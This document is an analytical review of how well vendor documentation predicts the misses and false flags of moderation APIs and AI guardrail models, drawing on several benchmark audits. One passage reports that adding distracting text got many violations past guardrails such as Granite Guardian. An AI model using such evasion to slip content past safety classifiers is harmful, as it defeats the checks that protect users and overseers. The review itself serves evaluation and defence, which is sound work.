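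Borderline labels explain only some of the misses. Harsh and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter and looser cut-offs, and the top of the ranking hardly changed. When they counted only texts scoring above 0.7 as unsafe, Llama Guard 4's overall recall rose to 50%. Most of this rise came from a change in the dataset mix, because the stricter cut-off removed three quarters of the unsafe texts from RealToxicityPrompts and none from the other datasets. On RealToxicityPrompts alone, the published figures imply that recall rose only from 22% to about 29%, so Llama Guard 4 still passed most of the texts that Perspective scored as clearly toxic.

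The BeaverTails results also have problems. Ji and colleagues labelled each question together with its answer, so a harmless question with a harmful answer counts as unsafe. A guardrail that receives only the question can't detect the harmful answer. The version of the dataset that Harsh and colleagues seem to have used has only 7,774 different questions, most of them with three answers. If the guardrails received only the questions, at least 3,779 of the 11,553 items were repeats.

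Some guardrails may also have been trained on these items. That version of BeaverTails has 30,207 question-answer pairs, and *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) puts its test portion at about 3,000. Harsh and colleagues started with 27,186, almost exactly the number left for training. Developers do train guardrails on this portion, including BeaverDam, which *GuardReasoner* mentions. Harsh and colleagues don't discuss this risk.

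All the safe texts in the benchmark also come from RealToxicityPrompts, so the false-positive rates measure only how often a guardrail flagged a web sentence that Perspective had rated as acceptable. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that using this single source may introduce bias, and say that the other three datasets contain only harmful material. But one of those is BeaverTails, and Ji and colleagues labelled about 43% of the pairs in its smaller version as safe.

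### What Llama Guard 4 was supposed to catch

Llama Guard 4 caught only 12% of the texts labelled as profanity, but this doesn't contradict Meta's documentation, because profanity isn't among the 14 categories of harm Meta lists for the guardrail. A deployer who wants to block swearing can see from the list that they need to add a category, which Meta allows. General harassment, where recall was 19%, isn't on the list either, although sexual harassment is. The 21% recall on threats is harder to judge. Meta doesn't list threats, but its category for violent crimes covers content that encourages violence, which might include some threats.

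Meta's list of categories explains the pattern of Llama Guard 4's misses better than keyword matching does. Harsh and colleagues report that the model missed 19% of "explicit" harm and 83% of "implicit" harm, and suggest that it matches keywords instead of understanding meaning. The first figure equals its average miss rate for violence and self-harm, and the second equals its average for harassment, profanity and threats. But profanity is about the easiest harm to find by keyword, and Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of it.

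The list doesn't explain the results for hate speech and sexual content, because both are on it. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the hate speech and 30% of the sexual content, compared with over 80% for violence and self-harm. This is the best evidence in the test of a failure that Meta should have disclosed. It still doesn't contradict the web page where Meta lists the categories, because Meta gives no error rates there and refers readers to a separate model card for technical details.

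The hate speech result is weak evidence even of an undisclosed failure. Meta defines hate as content that is hateful towards people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. But some of the hate speech in the test came from RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels were derived from Perspective's scores rather than from that definition, and Harsh and colleagues don't report recall for hate speech in each dataset separately. A test on texts that people had labelled using Meta's definition would settle whether there is an undisclosed failure.

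It's also impossible to calculate how many of the misses fell outside Meta's categories. The published counts for the eight kinds of harm add up to 78,380, but only 43,393 texts are unsafe, so the counts must include safe texts or count some texts more than once.

### The policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard

Whether an answer from gpt-oss-safeguard is correct depends on the policy it was given. Harsh and colleagues write that they used "NIST category-specific policy prompts" but don't print them. NIST, the US standards agency, includes safety as a broad category in its framework for managing AI risk, but Harsh and colleagues divided safety into eight kinds of harm themselves. They also don't say whether the model checked each text against all eight policies or only one. If it had only the policy on violence, "safe" would be the correct answer for a text full of swearing.

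OpenAI got much better results with its own policies. The same model had an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and 79.9% on ToxicChat, compared with 38.0% in the test by Harsh and colleagues. The share of harmful texts can't explain the gap with ToxicChat, because Harsh and colleagues used a much higher share (about 55%), which normally raises F1.

A different policy and task can reverse the ranking. *SafePro* (2026) tested whether guardrails recognise unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. It used a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that matched the benchmark's definition of unsafe, and the model detected 50.5% of the instructions. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which applies its own built-in policy, detected only 10.9%. This comparison favoured gpt-oss-safeguard, because Qwen3Guard did not receive the benchmark's definition.

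So the 25% recall doesn't contradict OpenAI's report. It fits OpenAI's warning that specially trained classifiers can do better, although nobody could have predicted from that warning that the model would miss three quarters of the unsafe texts. Testers now have at least one vendor policy to work with, because OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

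### One label that moved a guardrail from tenth place to first

Qwen3Guard came first in the test with a recall of 84%. It has three labels, "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have been 47%, and it would have come tenth.

The paper counts Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, on the grounds that the higher recall justifies the extra false flags. Its tables imply that this choice raised Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate from about 7% to 46%, so the top-ranked guardrail flagged almost half of the safe texts. The ranking doesn't show this because it is based on recall. The false-positive rate was about 11% for Llama Guard 4 and 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. (One of the paper's charts implies higher rates for both, but it doesn't agree with the accuracy figures in the main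 table.) Even with "controversial" counted as safe, Qwen3Guard caught nearly twice as much unsafe text as gpt-oss-safeguard at about the same false-positive rate, so the labelling choice only exaggerated a lead it already had.

Neither result contradicts the vendor. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or application. It describes a strict mode that treats such content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe.

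Qwen Team's own headline scores have a related weakness, because they use whichever of Qwen3Guard's two modes, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark. That method gives an average F1 of 89.3 on English prompts for the version that Harsh and colleagues tested. A deployer has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. Using one mode throughout would give an average of 85.6 for strict or 86.2 for loose, both below the 87.0 that Qwen Team reports for a competitor, PolyGuard. Qwen Team discloses the method in a note under the table, but a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that Qwen3Guard was ahead.

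### Checks before calling it a contradiction

Each of these checks can change what a result means, for both hosted APIs and downloadable models. A result that fails a check may still help a deployer with a similar setup, but it is poor evidence that the vendor's document is wrong.

- Do the test and the document describe the same version? Harsh and colleagues list DynaGuard, another of the 14 guardrails, with 8 billion parameters in one place and 4 billion in another.
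- Did the tester use the product as its makers intended? Harsh and colleagues gave GuardReasoner, which is supposed to reason first, a simplified prompt that asked for a one-word answer.
- Does the product claim to cover the language, format and kind of harm in the test? One of the 14 guardrails, Intel's Polite Guard, only grades politeness, yet its scores include recall on suicide and self-harm.
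- Who or what labelled the items, and did the labeller see the same text as the guardrail?
- Could the guardrail have seen the items in training?
- Is there a false-positive rate next to the recall, measured on harmless items that resemble real traffic?
- Does the tester make a competing product, and if so, who wrote the policy?

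## Did the documentation of moderation APIs predict their errors?

The documentation mostly did not predict the errors, usually because it left out information, not because it made false claims. The fullest evidence on hosted moderation APIs comes from *Lost in Moderation*, an audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025). In 2024 they sent about five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation API and Perspective. They also checked what each vendor had published about its product.

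### Five APIs and four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues could send text to the APIs and read the scores, but they couldn't look inside the models. They used four English datasets. Civil Comments contains long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focus on implicit hate, which attacks a group through stereotypes, irony or insinuation instead of slurs. For example, one ToxiGen sentence claims people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin.

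The researchers first measured each API's errors, overall and for text about eight groups, such as Muslims and people with disabilities. They then replaced one group's name with another's and checked whether the score changed. Finally, they estimated how much each word contributed to the wrong decisions. They ran the first two experiments in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July with consistent results, so a temporary fault probably doesn't explain the errors.

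For each API, the researchers picked the categories that best matched each dataset and took the highest score among them as the API's hate score. This makes the five products comparable, but it can also create errors that a careful deployer would avoid.

### Hate without slurs

Each cell of the table gives the API's miss rate, followed by its false-positive rate.

| API | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
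|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 20% / 44% | 8% / 8% |
| Google | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 4% / 77% | 2% / 58% |
| Microsoft | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 10% / 61% | 28% / 20% |
| OpenAI | 33% / 6% | 53% / 9% | 9% / 41% | 26% / 17% |
| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 42% | 21% / 3% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, and Amazon missed just over half. On HateXplain, where the hate is easier to spot, the APIs missed much less of it but flagged 41% to 77% of the harmless posts.

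OpenAI's miss rate of 33% on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half of ToxiGen's sentences are hateful, so the two error rates imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, a shorter 2024 paper by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer on four of the five APIs, gives the same accuracy with a miss rate of 56.0% and a false-positive rate of 33.2%. Those rates don't match the accuracy either, but if 33.2% should be 3.32%, they produce exactly the published accuracy and F1 (averaged over the hateful and harmless classes). OpenAI's API would then have missed a slightly larger share of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen than Amazon's did, and about the same share as it missed in SBIC.

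The choice of threshold accounts for part of the problem. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed about 2,940 of roughly 3,900 hateful sentences and wrongly flagged only about 47 of roughly 3,900 harmless ones. But its AUC was 0.83, which means its scores separated the two kinds of sentence fairly well. A deployer who tested Perspective on its own traffic could have found a better, lower threshold.

Some of the misses may also be labeling errors. A language model wrote ToxiGen's sentences, and a machine supplied some of the labels. To reduce such errors, Hartmann and colleagues kept only items on which the human annotators had agreed. Two of the researchers then read 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Depending on the API, they judged 7% to 12% of the misses not to be hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. They had particular doubts about ToxiGen's labels and caution against relying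 on labels alone.

The finding remains despite these doubts. If the sampled rates hold for ToxiGen, Perspective's miss rate would still be about 70% without any of the doubtful cases. Perspective and OpenAI also each missed more than half of the hateful texts in SBIC, which consists of real posts.

Hartmann and colleagues found no published performance measures for the Amazon, Google or Microsoft products. They also found no information from any of the five vendors on how well its product handles implicit hate, so this weakness counts as undisclosed by the standard of the previous section.

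The researchers list sexually explicit, sexually suggestive, offensive and profane content as the categories for Microsoft's Content Moderator. Hate is not on the list, so the product's 64% miss rate on hateful sentences without swear words mostly measures performance outside its scope. The result is a useful warning to anyone who bought Content Moderator to block racism, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft hid a failure.

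### Perspective's model cards

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, documented its product much better than the other vendors did. It published model cards, advice on thresholds, some information about where its training data came from, and caveats. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), the paper that proposed the format, used a Jigsaw toxicity model as one of its two examples.

Perspective's model cards reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on test data that Jigsaw had held back from training. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97, within that range, on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had also published. On the other datasets, the AUC was lower, at 0.83 on ToxiGen, 0.74 on SBIC and 0.70 on HateXplain.

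The lower figures don't contradict Jigsaw's model cards, which correctly reported a result on one kind of test data. But a deployer who took 0.97 as a general measure of quality would have been badly misled.

One likely cause of the drop is that Perspective had learned a particular annotation scheme. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a paper on the product's closure, that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the same scheme as Perspective's training data. A high score on such a benchmark shows that the model has learned the scheme, but is little evidence of how well it detects harm under other definitions. The other likely cause is that Perspective was built to score toxicity, which Jigsaw defines by a comment's rudeness and its effect on the discussion. The ToxiGen sentence about melanin is racist but not especially rude. Jigsaw published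 that definition, so deployers who wanted to block hate speech had some reason to run their own tests first.

Amazon Comprehend has no model card to compare with its results, but they show the same drop. Its AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments and between 0.73 and 0.79 on the other three datasets. Hartmann and colleagues (2024) suspected that Amazon had trained on Civil Comments. If Amazon had published only the Civil Comments result, customers would have expected the API to miss about 8% of hate, but it missed 52% on ToxiGen.

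Jigsaw's published documentation didn't mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to the 2026 paper by Hartmann and colleagues. An insult that began at character 600 could not affect the score. A deployer who knew about this limit could have split long comments.

The same paper warns against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Researchers know so much about its failures partly because Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own bias evaluations. No comparable evidence exists for the closed products.

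### Google's disclaimer and its false flags

Google Cloud tells customers of its text moderation service that they "shouldn't depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy" and that Google is "not responsible for interpreting or using these scores for business decisions". Yet on the same page, Google invites customers to set thresholds that suit their business and to use them for "comprehensive measures" against harmful content, which requires depending on the scores.

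The disclaimer is too vague to predict specific errors. It doesn't state whether to expect misses or false flags, although Google's errors in the audit were mostly false flags. On HateXplain, its service wrongly flagged 77% of the harmless posts.

The false flags fell very unevenly on different groups. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Hartmann and colleagues call the over-moderation "particularly alarming" and urge Google to recalibrate the model.

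Google's service may only have appeared to treat ordinary sentences about religion or disability as hate. It returns sixteen scores, and only some are for harmful content, such as "Toxic" and "Derogatory". Others are for topics that a customer may find sensitive, including "Religion & Belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Politics". A friendly sentence about a synagogue should get a high score for religion. The researchers list all sixteen categories in their configuration for hate speech, so a sentence could have been counted as hate because its highest score was for a topic.

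Google's results by group fit this explanation well. The table shows AUC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than chance. To make the groups comparable, the researchers mixed each group's texts with an equal number of random texts from the whole dataset.

| Group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 72 | 82 | 75 |
| Black | 66 | 68 | 66 |
| Female | 61 | 68 | 76 |
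| Latinx | 73 | – | 73 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 60 | 83 | 57 |
| Muslim | 57 | 42 | 50 |
| Jewish | 58 | 31 | 49 |
| Disability | 45 | – | 41 |

On every dataset, Google did worst on the groups that a religion or health score would affect. Several results are below 50, which means that harmless texts tended to score higher than hateful ones. The words that contributed most to Google's false flags also suggest that such scores played a part. They include "mormon", "hindu", "weapon" and "tax", and "tax" has no obvious connection to hate speech.

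A topic score would also explain two results in the audit that the researchers called difficult to reconcile. Google had falsely flagged text about Muslims, so they expected its scores to rise when they replaced "Christian" with "Muslim", but they found no such effect. Both words are about religion, so a score for religion would be high either way.

The researchers tried different combinations of Google's categories and still saw the high rate of false flags, which is evidence against this explanation. In the 2024 paper, they also wrote that they could not entirely rule out an error of their own. Running the harmless sentences again with only the "Toxic", "Derogatory" and "Insult" scores would easily settle the matter.

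If topic scores caused the errors, the useful warning was in Google's list of categories. Google describes the list as a mix of harmful categories and sensitive topics, and defines each one. A deployer who read the definitions would know not to delete a comment for scoring high on religion, which they could not have learned from the disclaimer about reliability.

### Group names that raise the score

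A fair API should give the same score to "being Muslim is fun" and "being Christian is fun". The five APIs gave the Muslim version an average score of 0.42 and the Christian version 0.36. Hartmann and colleagues made 34 such swaps, for example "gay" for "straight" and "women" for "men", in about 25,700 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain.

All five APIs gave higher scores to text with LGBTQIA+ terms. "Gay" had the largest effect, raising the score by 0.24 on average, enough to push a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. Amazon's API showed the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's showed the least bias overall. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained too little hate against Latino and Asian people. The audit supports no firm conclusion about disability,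 because the templates contained no suitable sentences and HateXplain supplied only 31.

To find out which words caused the errors, the researchers hid words from the APIs and measured how the scores changed. Names of groups, such as "gay" and "jews", made the APIs more likely to flag harmless text. Words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky", "brave" and "health", made them more likely to miss hateful text. Both errors come from relying too much on individual words. Implicit hate often avoids the usual names and slurs and may sound polite, so the APIs can miss it.

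The researchers also read 928 of the false flags. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false flags and 20% of Amazon's, compared with 6% of Perspective's. The APIs also wrongly flagged people who quoted hate to oppose it or used a reclaimed slur about themselves.

Perspective's vendor had disclosed this weakness years earlier. In 2018, Jigsaw's researchers reported that the model rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition on the problem, as Hartmann and colleagues (2026) recount. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how users discovered these false positives after the model had done well on its test data, and traces them to the labels on training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. These disclosures gave good warning of the direction of the model's errors.

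So this error made up the smallest share of false flags for the vendor that had written most about it. Amazon's API had the strongest bias against two religious groups, and the researchers found no caveats in its documentation. OpenAI now warns of possible demographic bias, but it published that warning in 2026 about a newer model. Five vendors are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a vendor that finds a bias will often try to fix it. If so, a deployer shouldn't treat a short list of limitations as a good sign.

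Earlier studies had found the same reaction to group names in freely available models, so someone who followed the research could have predicted many of these errors without documentation from the vendors. Hartmann and colleagues were surprised that the companies had apparently not corrected the problem. They conclude that vendors have not sufficiently documented which groups their products over-moderate and which they leave unprotected.

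### What has happened to the audited products

At least three of the five products have been discontinued or have a successor. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit's first queries, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Its replacement is Azure AI Content Safety. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old classifiers returned yes-or-no results instead of severity levels and worked only in English. Microsoft's transparency note describes the new service, so the audit, which tested the old one, can't confirm or contradict the note.

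OpenAI replaced its text-only model with a better one in September 2024, a month after the audit ended, so some of the audit's figures may be too pessimistic for today's users. Developers who choose the newest version also can't tell exactly which model they are using, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest".

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw offers customers no direct help with moving to another product. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. After the closure, researchers will still be able to study those scores but won't be able to test Perspective on new text.

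In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test of how well detectors recognise hate speech written by language models. They confirmed its overall findings, but think that bias in the data had made the detectors' weaknesses look slightly worse than they were. In their tests, OpenAI's newer model was slightly harder to evade deliberately than the old one.

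That is a modest improvement, and it was measured with imperfect labels. Becker and colleagues had too many texts to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, which agreed with a human on about 88% of a sample of 900 and was less reliable on texts about some groups, including Black and Asian people. Because OpenAI makes both GPT-5-mini and the moderation models, the labels may repeat some of those models' errors. The study doesn't show whether the new model misses fewer of the sentences in ToxiGen or SBIC.

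### Seven systems and the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems with one another instead of testing them against labels, which avoided the question of whose labels are right. The systems were the moderation APIs of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

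*AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, an article from the Annenberg School for Communication at the researchers' university, describes how they built 1.3 million test sentences. Each sentence began with "all" or "some" and named one of 125 groups. Most then added a hateful phrase, and some also called for excluding or harming the group. A minority were neutral or positive. The researchers used every combination, so they could change the group while keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

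The systems' ratings were more similar for hate based on race, gender and sexual orientation than for hate based on education, class or personal interests. Their ratings of statements about Christians also varied widely. Mistral's API was the most likely to label a sentence as hate speech, OpenAI's was less consistent, and GPT-4o and Perspective were the most measured.

These disagreements aren't necessarily errors. Vendors often define hate using a list of protected characteristics, as Meta does for Llama Guard 4, and education is not normally on the list. Two systems can therefore disagree about an insult to people without degrees while each follows its own definition. A deployer that switched vendors would still change which users' posts are removed.

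Some of the positive sentences used a slur in a compliment, along the lines of "all [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's API still treated the slur as harmful, while the other systems seemed to give more weight to the friendly meaning. Either policy is defensible, and better documentation could explain in one sentence which one a product follows. With that information, a forum for gay men and a children's game would probably choose different products.

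The study can't show which system is most accurate, because all seven could agree and still be wrong, for example by missing the same insult. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the results with people's judgments. The study's template sentences are also much more uniform than real posts, so disagreement on a real platform could be higher or lower.

### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch, a live-streaming platform, gives streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds back unwanted chat messages. Twitch doesn't sell AutoMod as an API, but streamers are in much the same position as deployers because they choose the settings and have to trust that the tool works as Twitch's descriptions suggest.

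In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) created streams that only their team could watch. Their bots posted more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, including ToxiGen and SBIC, and recorded which ones appeared in the chat. With the filters for discrimination and slurs at their maximum, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. Its recall was 41% on DynaHate, a set of sentences designed to fool classifiers, and 19% on SBIC comments that every annotator had found offensive. Recall was 7% on ToxiGen and 6% on another set of implicit hate.

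The researchers then took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. Twitch blocked all of the edited comments, which suggests that the originals had passed because they lacked slurs. AutoMod may not have blocked all of them itself, though. Some messages with slurs disappeared before they reached it, probably because of a separate Twitch blocklist.

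Twitch's community guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words in an empowering or affectionate sense "when such intent is clear". To test this, Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in educational or empowering statements. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at the "some filtering" level and 98.5% at the maximum. On the main test, going beyond the lowest active level improved performance by only about 1.1%. The strictest setting would therefore have given a streamer very little extra protection while blocking most of the few harmless statements that had still been getting through.

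This result comes closer to contradicting a vendor's document than anything in the API audit. It doesn't contradict the guidelines outright, because they describe what Twitch permits and don't promise that AutoMod can recognise a speaker's intent. The test also used only 20 phrases, which the researchers chose because they were sensitive, so the rate of false blocks in ordinary chat is surely much lower. But a streamer who runs a support group and has read the guidelines would reasonably expect its members' messages to appear.

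Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven open language models available at the time and asked them to judge comments without further training. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24% in the same comparison. These models may be too slow or expensive for a busy live chat, where a filter has to decide almost at once. If that is why Twitch uses a simpler filter, it could explain the trade-off next to the setting labelled "maximum".

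## Do model cards predict how guardrail models fail?

Model cards predict some failures of guardrail models, mostly failures to catch content the model was never meant to detect. For example, a guardrail whose listed categories don't include financial fraud will probably miss it. Cards are much less helpful for predicting false alarms, and a list of supported languages is a poor guide to how well a guardrail works in each of them.

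### Nineteen guardrails and a thousand rules

Most benchmarks use categories of harm that their designers made up. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built *GUARDSET-X* from over 150 official documents, such as social media platforms' community rules, bar associations' guidance and the EU's AI Act. They used GPT-4o to help extract over 1,000 rules in eight domains. They then had language models with few safety restrictions write texts that break each rule, and turned these into harmless texts on the same topic. For example, a request for help forging a court filing might become a question about how courts detect forgeries. The benchmark, first called Poly-Guard, has over 100,000 items, about half of them harmless.

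Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails, including several hosted services. The table shows the percentage of violations that seven of them caught in six areas.

| Guardrail | Messaging apps | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 82 | 86 | 74 | 84 | 55 | 90 |
| WildGuard | 85 | 77 | 64 | 65 | 50 | 86 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55 | 61 | 66 | 23 | 29 | 76 |
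| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 28 | 53 | 33 | 44 | 37 | 80 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 30 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 15 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Azure's scores of zero were predictable from Microsoft's transparency note. None of the four kinds of harm in the note is financial, so a bank that read it had no reason to expect the product to catch insider trading. The same is true of ShieldGemma, which targets only sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, according to *AprielGuard*.

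Scope explains less of the results for messaging apps, where Azure missed 87% of the violations. Azure's categories leave out some of what the platforms' rules cover, such as impersonation, but they do include hate speech. Across all 19 guardrails, the average F1 on Instagram's rules was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity.

A list of categories can also understate what a product can do. IBM does not list finance, law or education among the risks that Granite Guardian targets, yet the model did very well in all three. Kang and colleagues suspect that this is because IBM focused its training on business content. IBM's category for unethical behaviour may be another reason, since it covers anything that violates "moral or legal standards".

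Bedrock caught 27% to 80% of violations, depending on the domain, and all of these results are consistent with AWS's advertised "up to 88%".

The labels come from the instructions given to the models that wrote the texts, so some are probably wrong. Virtue AI, an AI security company, helped fund the research and employs some of the researchers, though its products weren't among the 19.

### How many harmless texts they flagged

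About half the items are harmless, so the published recall and F1 imply a false-positive rate of roughly 2 × recall ÷ F1 − recall − 1. For Granite Guardian (3B), that is about 4% in finance and 48% in messaging apps. A bank would probably be happy with the model, but a chat app using it would block nearly half of its harmless messages on sensitive topics.

These estimates are rough. For the smallest ShieldGemma model, the formula gives impossible rates above 100% in two domains, so the published scores are probably averages over many risk categories. The harmless texts are also deliberately difficult, so the rates on ordinary conversation would be much lower.

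In law, Llama Guard 4 caught 66% of the violations but also flagged an estimated 67% of the harmless texts, so its flags did almost nothing to distinguish the two. Meta's list of categories includes specialised advice, such as legal and financial advice, so the guardrail may be reacting to the subject of law itself. The first Llama Guard, which had no such category, missed 94% of the violations in law but flagged only about 2% of the harmless texts.

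A deployer could have guessed from the list of categories that Llama Guard 4 would flag legal questions too readily, but not that it would do no better than chance. IBM's documentation for Granite Guardian contains no warning about false flags.

Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails have a "conservative bias", meaning they tolerate misses to avoid false flags. Their evidence is that average precision on social media was 0.70 while average recall was 0.48. On a balanced set, those averages correspond to flagging about 20% of the harmless texts, so the guardrails may have leaned towards misses, but they still raised many false flags.

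They also tested deliberate evasion by taking violations that five of the best guardrails had all caught and adding text meant to distract or mislead the guardrail. This got 20% of the violations past WildGuard, a guardrail from the Allen Institute for AI, and 93% past Granite Guardian (5B). IBM's documentation for a slightly later version of Granite Guardian warns that adversarial attacks may lead to unexpected or harmful outputs, a hedge that would be equally true of both models.

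### Are newer versions better?

A new version of a guardrail can do worse than the old one on some kinds of harm, which a customer would not normally expect. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on Instagram's rules, divided into 23 categories of risk. The average F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.61, mainly because the newer versions covered more kinds of harm. On misinformation, for example, F1 rose from 0.05 to 0.69. But on hate speech it peaked at 0.78 with Llama Guard 3 and fell to 0.73 with Llama Guard 4.

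That drop is small enough to be noise, and it is weak evidence that guardrails generally get worse at detecting common harms as they learn to detect new ones. Harsh and colleagues also measured poor performance by Llama Guard 4 on hate speech, but their labels were unreliable.

Some declines in other domains were much larger. On rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, F1 was 0.64 for Llama Guard 2, 0.33 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 0.06 for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 2 had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 4 in every domain except social media. The improvement on Instagram's rules is therefore weak evidence of how a law firm or a school would fare after upgrading.

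Some of Llama Guard 2's lead comes from flagging too much, though. On a balanced set, a guardrail that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Llama Guard 2 got its F1 of 0.62 in law by flagging nearly everything, including about 92% of the harmless texts, by the same estimate as before. Its lead on the GDPR is more genuine, since it caught 60% of the violations and wrongly flagged roughly 27% of the harmless texts.

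The same problem undermines another of the paper's findings, that smaller guardrails sometimes beat larger ones. The evidence includes the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which had an average F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.42 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the small model flagged about half of everything, and its precision was close to 50% in every domain, so it did no better than random guessing. There may have been a mistake in the setup, because the small model does clearly better than chance on other benchmarks.

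Of the vendors, IBM comes closest to warning that a newer version can be worse, since the comparison published by Ollama includes Granite Guardian's small drop on safety tests. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3.5 similarly shows that a more advanced setting can be worse. The model can reason before it answers, and the card gives results with and without reasoning for several custom policies. Reasoning raised the score on a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it on a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73. A film company that read the card would know to leave reasoning off, or at least to test both settings.

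Meta's web page on Llama Guard 4 contains no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the model improved on its predecessor.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis published a comparison of guardrails on prompts from three datasets. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 of the prompts, WildGuardTest 1,699 and XSTest only 450. The headline F1 weights the three datasets equally, so XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, gets a third of the weight despite supplying only 6% of the prompts.

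Some models caught more harm but blocked more innocent prompts, and others did the opposite. Artificial Analysis concluded that there is "no single best guardrail". It suggests that consumer chat services favour models that block fewer innocent prompts, and that clinical tools and child-safety teams favour models that catch more harm.

NVIDIA was a partner in this work and made several of the tested models. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt it used so others can check. Still, two of the three datasets also appear on NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3.5, so NVIDIA already knew how that model performed on them. The third, ToxicChat, is the only one made of real traffic.

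The models were also set up differently. NVIDIA's and Meta's used their built-in categories. Granite Guardian 4.1, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard need a written policy or criterion, so Artificial Analysis wrote a broad one for each. ShieldGemma's covered more than the four kinds of harm the model is meant to detect. This choice is reasonable for a general comparison, but a low score for any of these three could be due to the policy rather than the model.

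NVIDIA's card states false-positive rates only for questions about images. Readers have to calculate the rate for harmless text that sounds alarming from the card's XSTest results, an accuracy of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.85. If NVIDIA used the full set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, these scores imply that the model caught about 191 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 59 of the safe ones. That is a false-positive rate of roughly 24%, though rounding in the reported scores means it could be anywhere from 17% to 28%.

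A deployer would have to do this arithmetic to find out that about a quarter of these harmless questions get flagged.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) think guardrails react this way because of the usual training method, since a model that only has to produce the word "safe" or "unsafe" can rely on a few telling phrases. In *Safety Reconstructed*, they fed guardrails a prompt a little at a time and recorded the probability each assigned to the prompt being unsafe. In a request based on one of XSTest's prompts, the words "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving them to another place in the sentence could reverse it. The researchers were arguing for a different kind of guardrail that they had built themselves, but their explanation fits the false alarms on group names that Hartmann and colleagues found in moderation APIs.

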